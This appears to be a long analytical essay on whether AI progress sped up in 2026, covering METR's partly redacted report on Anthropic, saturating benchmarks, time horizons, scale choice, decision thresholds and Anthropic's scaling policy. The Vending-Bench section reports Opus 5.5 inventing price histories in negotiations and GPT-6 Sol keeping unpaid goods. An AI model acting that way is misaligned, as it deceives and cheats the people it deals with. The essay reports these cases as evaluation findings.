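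In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI could speed up its own development, updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon. AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation until it reaches superintelligence, although people were drawing the two conclusions together.

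An explosion requires a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate even if computing power stays fixed. Davidson divides the loop into three steps:

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in the ECI had brought a large rise in useful labour, so he now thinks this step much stronger than before.
- **From more labour to more total research effort.** Progress had roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power. This counts against the view that computing power is already a strict bottleneck, but it could still become one later.
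- **From more effort to better models.** Some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so he thinks this step is a little stronger.

He infers from this division that anyone who accepts that progress is faster but doubts that AI supplied the labour has to explain the gain at another step. The more someone favours nostalgebraist's explanation, for instance, the more they should revise their view of the third step. But that revision need not apply to future progress, because a single improvement in training methods can raise the pace without making later improvements easier.

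Davidson's second step depends on his claim, which Tadepalli disputes, that growth in labour had accelerated but growth in computing power had not. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, the speed-up is weaker evidence that labour can drive research without more chips, and a later shortage of computing power becomes more likely. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, but the material Anthropic removed includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

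Tadepalli also questions the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. People with long timelines often argue that this step needs data from other fields, which is slow to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give these people no reason to change their minds about it. This is a sound objection to predicting superintelligence in 2027 from METR's report, but it doesn't affect Davidson's first conclusion.

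Tadepalli's evidence from Google is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind, but its Gemini 4 models brought it back among the leaders in November. Its published figures on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that if better internal AI were the main source of progress, the company with weaker internal models should not have caught up. But a follower can catch up by adopting methods that others have already found, and he grants that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains. DeepMind's return is better evidence against one company pulling permanently ahead than against AI speeding up research at all of them.

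He calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If someone moved their forecast a long way on METR's estimate and would have treated a high figure in OpenAI's survey as confirmation, they should be willing to move it back on evidence such as that survey. Mowshowitz was impatient with people who updated late, but he also worried that some were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

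### Trusting evidence that nobody else can check

When METR states a conclusion but cannot show the evidence, outsiders have only its word. The more likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if it were false, the less they should change their views.

Several facts make a false conclusion less likely. METR had not expected a large acceleration, so it was not confirming its own forecast. It had publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May. It prominently disclosed the redactions and its team member's job offer. Because METR was free to share its main conclusions, Anthropic could not turn "no change" into "twice as fast" by redacting passages.

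The redactions prevent anyone else from finding mistakes. titotal could find faults in the AI 2027 forecast because its model was public, but a similar fault in METR's analysis of algorithmic progress might go unnoticed. Much of the data came from Anthropic, as did the interviewees, who may share the enthusiasm that staff expressed in the polls. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Any resulting bias could run in either direction, since a company might want investors to see fast progress and regulators to see slow progress.

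The two main findings therefore deserve different weights. Outsiders can partly check the 1.9, because the AECI chart is public, dprkay could redraw it, and nostalgebraist found a similar bend in the ordinary ECI, but they have almost no way to check the 80%. A forecaster might have previously expected AI to make progress 1.2 times as fast, and now give a 60% chance that METR's implied 1.7 is about right and a 40% chance that the old figure was. Their average would be 1.5, which is a large revision but still well below the 1.7 that the group treated as settled when it filtered its model to match that figure.

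They should also count METR's report only once, however many forecasters update on it. Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also gave shorter timelines that month, and Mowshowitz lists them among those reassessing their views after the report. Forecasters who read the same redacted document may add good reasoning about what it implies, but if METR was wrong about AI's share, they will mostly be wrong too.

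Future releases will allow a better test of the pace. If the AECI keeps rising by 29 points a year, the best Claude model in April 2027, a year after Mythos Preview, should score about 188. If the AECI instead jumped once and then returned to its old slope, that model should score about 172. The test requires Anthropic to release its strongest model by then, or at least publish its score, and the index to have enough hard benchmarks to measure it.

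## When the tests cannot show the capability

The April 2027 test of Anthropic's pace will work only if the index still contains benchmarks that are hard for the best model. METR had already run short of hard tasks in early 2026. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. In January it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the longest ones that the suite could no longer measure the model precisely.

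### How a suite runs out of hard tasks

Ordinary benchmarks have a maximum score. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) reports that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to astronomy. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a better model has almost no room to score higher. A time horizon has no maximum, but METR estimates it from the task lengths at which a model starts to fail, so when a model rarely fails, the estimate becomes very uncertain instead of levelling off.

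METR's Joel Becker told Lee that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, but that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. By April, METR's chart showed a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

A simple version of METR's curve shows where this uncertainty comes from. Suppose a suite's 20 hardest tasks each take a person 12 hours, and a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical.

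| True 50% horizon | Expected number of the 20 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 10.0 |
| 24 hours | 12.9 |
| 48 hours | 15.3 |
| 96 hours | 17.1 |
| 192 hours | 18.3 |

Luck typically moves the number of tasks a model solves by about two either way, and doubling its true horizon from 48 hours to 96 adds fewer than two. Suppose an analyst expects a 48-hour horizon and will call a model above trend only if it solves at least 19 tasks. A model with a true horizon of 96 hours would pass about 20% of the time, and one with a true horizon of 48 hours about 4%. Someone who gave the longer horizon a 30% chance should therefore lower that only to about 26% if the model doesn't pass. The same imprecision can create an apparent jump, so a very high estimate from a nearly exhausted suite needs just as much caution.

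Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also expects METR would struggle to find experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on one task. In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could create enough hard tasks of the same kind to keep measuring agents until the end of the year.

### Tasks that a model can check for itself

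A suite can also miss an ability because of the kind of tasks it contains. In his Redwood Research post of April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that he had underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He had expected these horizons to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible. Twenty times METR's 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work.

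The figure of 20 is a judgement based on a few demonstrations. In one, Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt also set AIs to work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then occasionally reminded them to keep going or to clean up their code. The AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On an AI research task that depended more on finding good ideas, they made only between a few days and a little over a week of progress.

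Greenblatt attributes this to a model's ability to write its own tests for such a project and correct its work until it passes them. The model still makes bad decisions, but few of them ruin the project. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps. Without checking, it has a 50% chance of finishing a project of about 69 steps. If its tests catch 75% of the mistakes and it fixes those, it can finish a project four times as long with the same odds. At 95% the project can be 20 times as long, and at 99% it can be 100 times as long. A modest gain in catching errors can therefore extend the horizon greatly, which is why Greenblatt thinks superexponential growth has already begun on these tasks.

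Greenblatt had underestimated the effect of easy checking because it helps both when a company trains a model and when the model does the task. Other tasks have a clear result that a company can use in training, but the model cannot easily check its work as it goes. He thinks performance drops much more from the first kind of task to the second than from the second to work that is hard for anyone to check.

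Better prompting and software tools might have raised METR's estimates somewhat, but he attributes most of the gap to real differences between the tasks. METR's 12 hours could therefore be about right for its own suite but a poor guide to what AI could do on other tasks. It can also be too high. Greenblatt thought horizons were two to three times shorter than METR's on tasks chosen at random from inside AI companies. The same models' horizons would differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or more than five doublings, between those tasks and the easily checked ones.

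This makes the 20-fold gap weaker evidence about automated AI research than it appears. Most AI research requires expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try, so the rest of the work would soon slow down a company whose AI excelled only at easily checked software.

### METR's tasks of November 2026

Cotra was too pessimistic, because Kinniment and colleagues built the harder tasks and used them to measure a horizon of 27 hours for the best public models. METR still warned in the report's title that capabilities were "getting harder to measure". The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

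AI models did worse at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

The evaluation-design test may have the opposite fault from METR's old suite, because its standard may be too high to register early progress. If a model had a 10% chance of designing something useful on each attempt, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time. A model that was nearly good enough could therefore score the same as one that was far from it. Scores on philosophical arguments can rise gradually, so that test is better for tracking a trend. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving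 on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that progress on these tasks is lagging but has not stopped.

### Running a business

Forecasters disagree about whether the gains in coding and mathematics will spread to messy work, such as running a shop, where feedback is slow and success has many causes. Those who expect this can point to Greenblatt's suggestion that faster progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text, might soon improve models' judgement. Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check the answer, and that Epoch AI found acceleration only on measures of that kind.

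Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests this by having a model run a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refunds, and some suppliers try to cheat it. The score is its final account balance. Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. The best score has risen roughly linearly, by about $822 a month.

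Newer models do not always score higher. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5. The difference is smaller than the stated error of about $2,100 on Opus 5's score, so it may be due to chance. A more serious problem is that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real business might lose its suppliers or be taken to court for this, so the simulated profits probably overstate how well these models would do as managers.

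Real shops have done much worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a newspaper's account of an Andon Labs shop that had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. An earlier AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its stock. These failures and the Stockholm café's are good evidence that the models of the time could not manage a shop reliably. They are weaker evidence about the trend, because each shop is a single case and new shops run by people also fail.

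The newest test gives even less information about profit. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and run them with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent little. The five Claude businesses made 11 sales in total but lost about $203 each.

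A capable person's new business would probably also lose money in its first 77 hours, especially if it had to pay for advertising and could not contact potential customers directly. The losses therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Ranking the models by profit also rewarded a model that hardly tried. A longer run that compared the models with human founders under the same rules would be much more informative.

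### Real tasks inside AI companies

Office and research work avoids some of these problems, because employers can compare an AI's work with what they expect from staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Even the two models at the top of the ECI, a capability index, fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee, though a pass-or-fail standard does not show how far short they fell.

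OpenAI has measured how often AI agents complete tasks its researchers give them. The agents complete 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

Naam thinks such gaps are a reason to distrust forecasts based on METR's chart. He matched models by ECI score and calculated that METR's trend implies time horizons, at 80% success, 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, but real work is much messier.

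Part of the gap may come from who was timed. On METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If the same ratio applied here, 27 hours for a newcomer would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours for someone who knows the project, a range that includes the two to four hours in OpenAI's figure. At 50% success, the two results might therefore describe much the same ability.

Naam's 33-fold gap is too large for this explanation alone. But some real tasks are impossible as stated, which is rare in a carefully checked test suite. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. This would shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. Naam is still right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an experienced employee's work.

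Both sides could name results in advance that would change their minds. Suppose those who expect the gains to spread give a 60% chance that some model will meet Epoch AI's employee standard by the end of 2027, and sceptics give 15%. A reader who gives each view a 50% chance of being right should raise the first to 80% if a model succeeds and lower it to about 32% if none does. A profitable year in several real shops should also move sceptics towards the first view. Those who expect the gains to spread should become less confident if METR's software horizon doubles three more times while scores on its judgement tests stay the same. Three doublings would take about eleven months at the recent pace.

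### Whether any scale has equal steps

Even a test suite with enough hard tasks of every kind would not settle what it means for AI to progress faster. Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, but two equal rises on an AI index may not be equal gains in ability. Claims about speed need equal steps because they compare how much ability changed in different periods.

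He uses the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 to show that the size of an improvement depends on the scale. METR had estimated their time horizons at 293 and 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two-second horizon and Opus 4.5's.

The ECI has a less obvious version of the same problem. Epoch AI assumes that scores on all benchmarks follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. Under this assumption, for instance, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 73%. Other curves can fit about as well, and without a fixed shape for all benchmarks, the data give only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

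Lewis also suggests that a change in the tasks could have produced the 2024 acceleration. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement will appear to speed up once models reach them. In support, he notes that, oddly, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits one curve to the whole range, and removing the easy failures makes that curve steeper, so it falls below 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis does not think his explanation of the 2024 acceleration is proven, but it could be tested by fitting the two groups of tasks separately.

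ErnestScribbler's robustness check tests only the narrower concern that errors in the human times distort the trend. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the doubling time. Whether each doubling is an equal gain in ability remains open.

The best reply to Lewis is that a timeline does not need a scale with equal steps. Stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the order of the models, their release dates, or the number of months by which one company trails another at a given level. If a model first completes a certain month-long project in June 2027, that date is the same on every scale. Forecasters who care about such dates can accept most of Lewis's argument and still make well-defined predictions.

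Forecasters need to choose a scale when they extend a trend beyond existing models, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. They can check which scale's trends have best predicted later results, as Epoch AI did with its competing curves. That is a good practical test, though it cannot establish that the same trend will hold for messy work. A claim such as "twice as fast" should therefore come with a prediction of what AI will be able to do and by when.

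Which of two models ranks higher can depend on what an index covers. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Someone forecasting automated coding has good reason to prefer the software engineering score.

### Indicators other than benchmarks

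Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad, since people care directly about income and jobs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two indicators of real use to its forecasts, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the programming speed-up. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, but the speed-up such an AI would provide is easier to estimate.

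Their simple model assumes that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially:

months to an automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present speed-up, U is the speed-up an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time of the extra speed, which is the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo's central values are u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

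The result is not very sensitive to the present speed-up. If the speed-up is only 1.5-fold, the wait grows by one doubling, or five months. A mistake in the doubling time matters more. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, the wait is about 15 months, and if it is 8 months, the wait is about 34.

The doubling time depends heavily on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. Lifland and colleagues point out that any exaggeration by staff would not affect the growth rate if it stayed constant. But if 1.25 was accurate and the later figure should have been 2, the extra speed doubled every three and a half months instead of every two. Kokotajlo uses five months partly because researchers he respects think growth is slower than the surveys imply.

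Customers pay for far more kinds of work than any test suite covers, so revenue could reveal useful abilities that benchmarks miss. But revenue can also rise because customers find new uses for existing models, or stay flat because a company lacks the chips to serve a better one. A few months of flat revenue are therefore weak evidence that AI capabilities have stopped improving.

Companies also publish measures of their own research activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with these figures because research has many bottlenecks. Anthropic proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, which would help outsiders separate AI's contribution from the effect of more chips.

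Pretraining loss, a more technical indicator, measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's trend but objected that loss leaves out everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

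The omission is clear in his examples of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had similar losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) also gives his figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Ability rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, more than a year's progress at Anthropic's old pace, with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3, though it had the lowest loss of these four models. A forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the gains from reasoning models, which account for much of the 2024 acceleration. Kaplan adds that companies can shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement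 learning, which could be more dangerous.

Lower loss might still help with the abilities that coding suites measure worst. Greenblatt thinks that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, except in the fields companies train on heavily. He guesses that pretraining is progressing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If he is right, GPT-4.5 should compare better with o3 on tests of judgement than on mathematics and code.

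## What waiting costs and what moving early costs

A forecaster who thinks a sharp acceleration in AI progress is unlikely may still have good reason to prepare for one, because the decision to act depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do as well as on the evidence. The forecast itself should depend only on the evidence.

### How likely is likely enough

Suppose a government is considering a precaution against a sudden acceleration. If it acts and no acceleration comes, it has wasted C, the cost of the precaution. If the acceleration comes and the government has not acted, it loses L, the damage the precaution would have prevented minus what the precaution would have cost. When the probability of an acceleration is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and not acting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is therefore the better choice when

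p > C / (C + L)

If L equals C, the government should act when the probability is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if L is nine times C, and to 1% if L is 99 times C.

In the opening example of missing evidence, two forecasters began at 30%, saw the same flat chart and ended at 27% and 4%. If the threshold for keeping the precaution is 10%, the forecaster at 27% should keep it and the one at 4% should drop it. A flat chart moves someone from 30% to below 10% only if they thought a real acceleration had more than about a 75% chance of showing up on it.

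Two people who agree on the probability of an acceleration can still disagree about what to do, because one of them thinks the precaution is expensive or the damage would be small. Someone can also think an acceleration probably isn't happening and still spend money preparing for it.

The rule is easy to abuse when L is a guess about a catastrophe. A large enough L pushes the threshold close to zero and seems to justify any precaution. The main protection is to estimate C just as carefully, including the chance that the precaution itself does serious harm.

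### What waiting buys

Waiting is useful if new evidence could change the decision. Suppose the belief is 30%, C is 1 unit and L is 9 units. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.7 units, because there is a 70% chance that the precaution is needless.

Now suppose a test will report in a year, with a 90% chance of detecting a real acceleration and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the government waits and acts only on a positive result, it has a 3.5% chance of wasting the precaution and a 3% chance of missing a real acceleration, for a combined expected loss of about 0.31 units. There is also a 27% chance that the test detects a real acceleration and the government acts a year late. Waiting is still better if that delay does less than about 1.5 units of harm. If most of the damage would happen within the year and be irreversible, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 2.7 units, nearly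 four times the expected loss from acting at once.

A weak test makes waiting pointless. If the test would detect a real acceleration only 20% of the time, a negative result leaves the probability of an acceleration at 27% and a positive one raises it to 63%. Both are above the threshold for acting, so the government would act either way, just a year later.

Benchmark trends remain a weak test for longer than people may expect. In the earlier example, where the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a forecaster who starts with a 30% probability that the change is real and sees no bend in the trend would take 15 or 16 months to drop below 10%. If the change was real, the time horizon would have grown about 15-fold by then.

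Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses a reason to think that waiting does less harm than this. Developers have to try out self-driving cars and travel-booking agents in the real world so that the systems can learn from their failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. If most uses of AI work like this, society has time to respond after an ability arrives and before it has its main effects. The argument applies less well to AI research, because a company can test a research agent on its own projects with its own staff.

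### Waiting for an alarm

Many people who put off acting expect a clearer sign later. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a sign that everyone accepted as a reason to act on AGI. He compared the situation to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

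Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person hides their worry and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm solves this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be more like smoke, which people can always explain away.

Even inventors have misjudged how close their own work was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew a powered aircraft. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these examples because the forecasts were wrong, so they cannot show how often experts make such mistakes. He grants that people had also said "fifty years" when it was true. He claims that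 not knowing how to build something feels much the same two years beforehand as fifty years beforehand. If he is right, an expert's statement that they can't see how to do it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between those two cases.

If a breakthrough has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is 20 years, even on the day before it arrives.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A recent result on that test had been between 50% and 60%, and within months scores improved greatly,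 although they did not reach 80%. This is only an anecdote, but his question is a good one for anybody who is waiting, because a person confident that AGI is decades away should find it easy to name something AI won't do in the next two years.

Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of the essay but doubts that alarms are how people usually escape danger. In a rerun of the smoke experiment that added a fire alarm, the people sitting with actors still stayed where they were. In another experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do.

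In her view, evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment by raising the problem early, which makes it easier for others to follow. The fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. A society that believed the earth was flat could change its mind without any single event settling the matter for everyone. She admits the process looks unhealthy and may not be good enough for AI. She advises correcting for the bias in one's own judgement and looking for ways to reduce it in the wider discussion.

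Grace also suggests that alarms could help in a more modest way, by giving a cautious person something fairly objective to point to so that they don't have to defend their own judgement. She compares this to a hypochondriac showing a reading from a blood oxygen monitor. People can build similar signals for AI. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish measures of how much of their AI research AI does, how well they oversee what AI agents do, and how they divide up their computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these numbers. An outside evaluator's figure is easier to act on than an employee's impression that things are speeding up.

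The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 gives some support to both Grace and Yudkowsky. Several forecasters changed their minds within two weeks without an event that everyone accepted as an alarm, as Grace would expect. But the evidence was still open to dispute because METR's alternative analyses disagreed widely, which fits Yudkowsky's view.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

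A company does not have to wait for general agreement if it decides beforehand which measurement will make it act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has such a rule for AI that automates AI research. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

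- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

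Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 times 9). The policy adds that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

Whether a measurement meets the first condition depends partly on the baseline. METR's estimate of 1.9 uses an average of the earlier pace. If Anthropic's fastest stretch without much help from AI was 20% above that average, the same data would give a ratio of 1.6. The second condition is easier to meet, because AI could account for a substantial part of the acceleration even if its share is only about 45%, as Tadepalli's argument implies.

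The published statements approached the threshold over about three months.

| Date (2026) | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| By early November | Claude Haiku system card | Speed-up of about 1.7 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
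| 5 November | METR | Pace about 1.9 times the earlier one |
| 6 November | Cotra | The threshold seems to have been crossed |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | The threshold is met, on the basis of expected progress |

Mowshowitz reported the figures from the Opus and Haiku cards. Cotra reached her conclusion by comparing METR's report with the wording of the policy, and called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. The measurement alone made it a close case, since 1.9 is slightly below 2 and the estimate is uncertain. But Anthropic's expectations also count under the policy. If Anthropic measures 1.9 and expects its next models to help more, it should expect to pass 2 soon.

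METR had looked at the models of an earlier date, 15 July. It agreed with Anthropic that their catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

Zinner also traces how Anthropic's warnings to investors changed. On 26 October the company said it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". According to the filing, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators; by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished.

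If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, almost four months passed before it said so. At METR's estimated pace, Anthropic made progress in that time that would have taken more than seven months at its old rate. A delay of a given length therefore matters more once progress has sped up. Using forecasts can shorten the delay, but it makes the decision harder to check. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, and when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

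Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. It plans to do ambitious security research and test its models' behavior thoroughly. It also intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, but Anthropic writes in the policy that these goals "are not hard commitments".

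An earlier version was much stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a rule under which the company would have stopped training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI was safe. Anthropic dropped the rule in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That is a serious objection to pausing alone, but it doesn't apply to keeping better logs or improving security.

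Carrying out the current plans would do fairly little harm if the acceleration turned out to be a false alarm, since better logs and security are useful in any case. Under the rule for acting, even a low probability of acceleration justifies them, so waiting for the pace to double before triggering them seems late. According to the policy, it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version as its current policy.

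### Regulating before the evidence is strong

Governments face a similar choice but usually have less information than the companies. The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm, because AI can change faster than researchers can study it.

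Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 against demanding strong evidence before any regulation. They pointed out that the available evidence gives a biased picture of the risks, because companies choose much of what they disclose and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect new kinds of harm. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also spent decades delaying regulation by calling for more research.

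They concluded that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to document their systems and give outsiders access. Such rules make sense while waiting for clearer evidence, because they are less burdensome than restrictions on training and make a real acceleration more likely to show. A flat benchmark trend would then be stronger evidence against one. Mowshowitz supports a similar proposal from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let Congress see the evidence that METR had to leave out, whatever legislators believe about the pace of AI.

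The effect of a weak safety argument also depends on who has the burden of proof. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this. That finding does not imply that the risk is high, so it has no consequences if a regulator must prove danger before acting. If the company must prove safety, however, it has to do more work before it continues. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations take this stricter approach and ask developers to make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe.

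Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and warn against drastic policies based on speculative forecasts. They also doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, and the rule for acting depends most on that probability.

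They prefer to improve resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from any kind of harm. Examples include stronger defences against hacking, better reporting of AI incidents and more technical expertise in government. They think limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make society less resilient, because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

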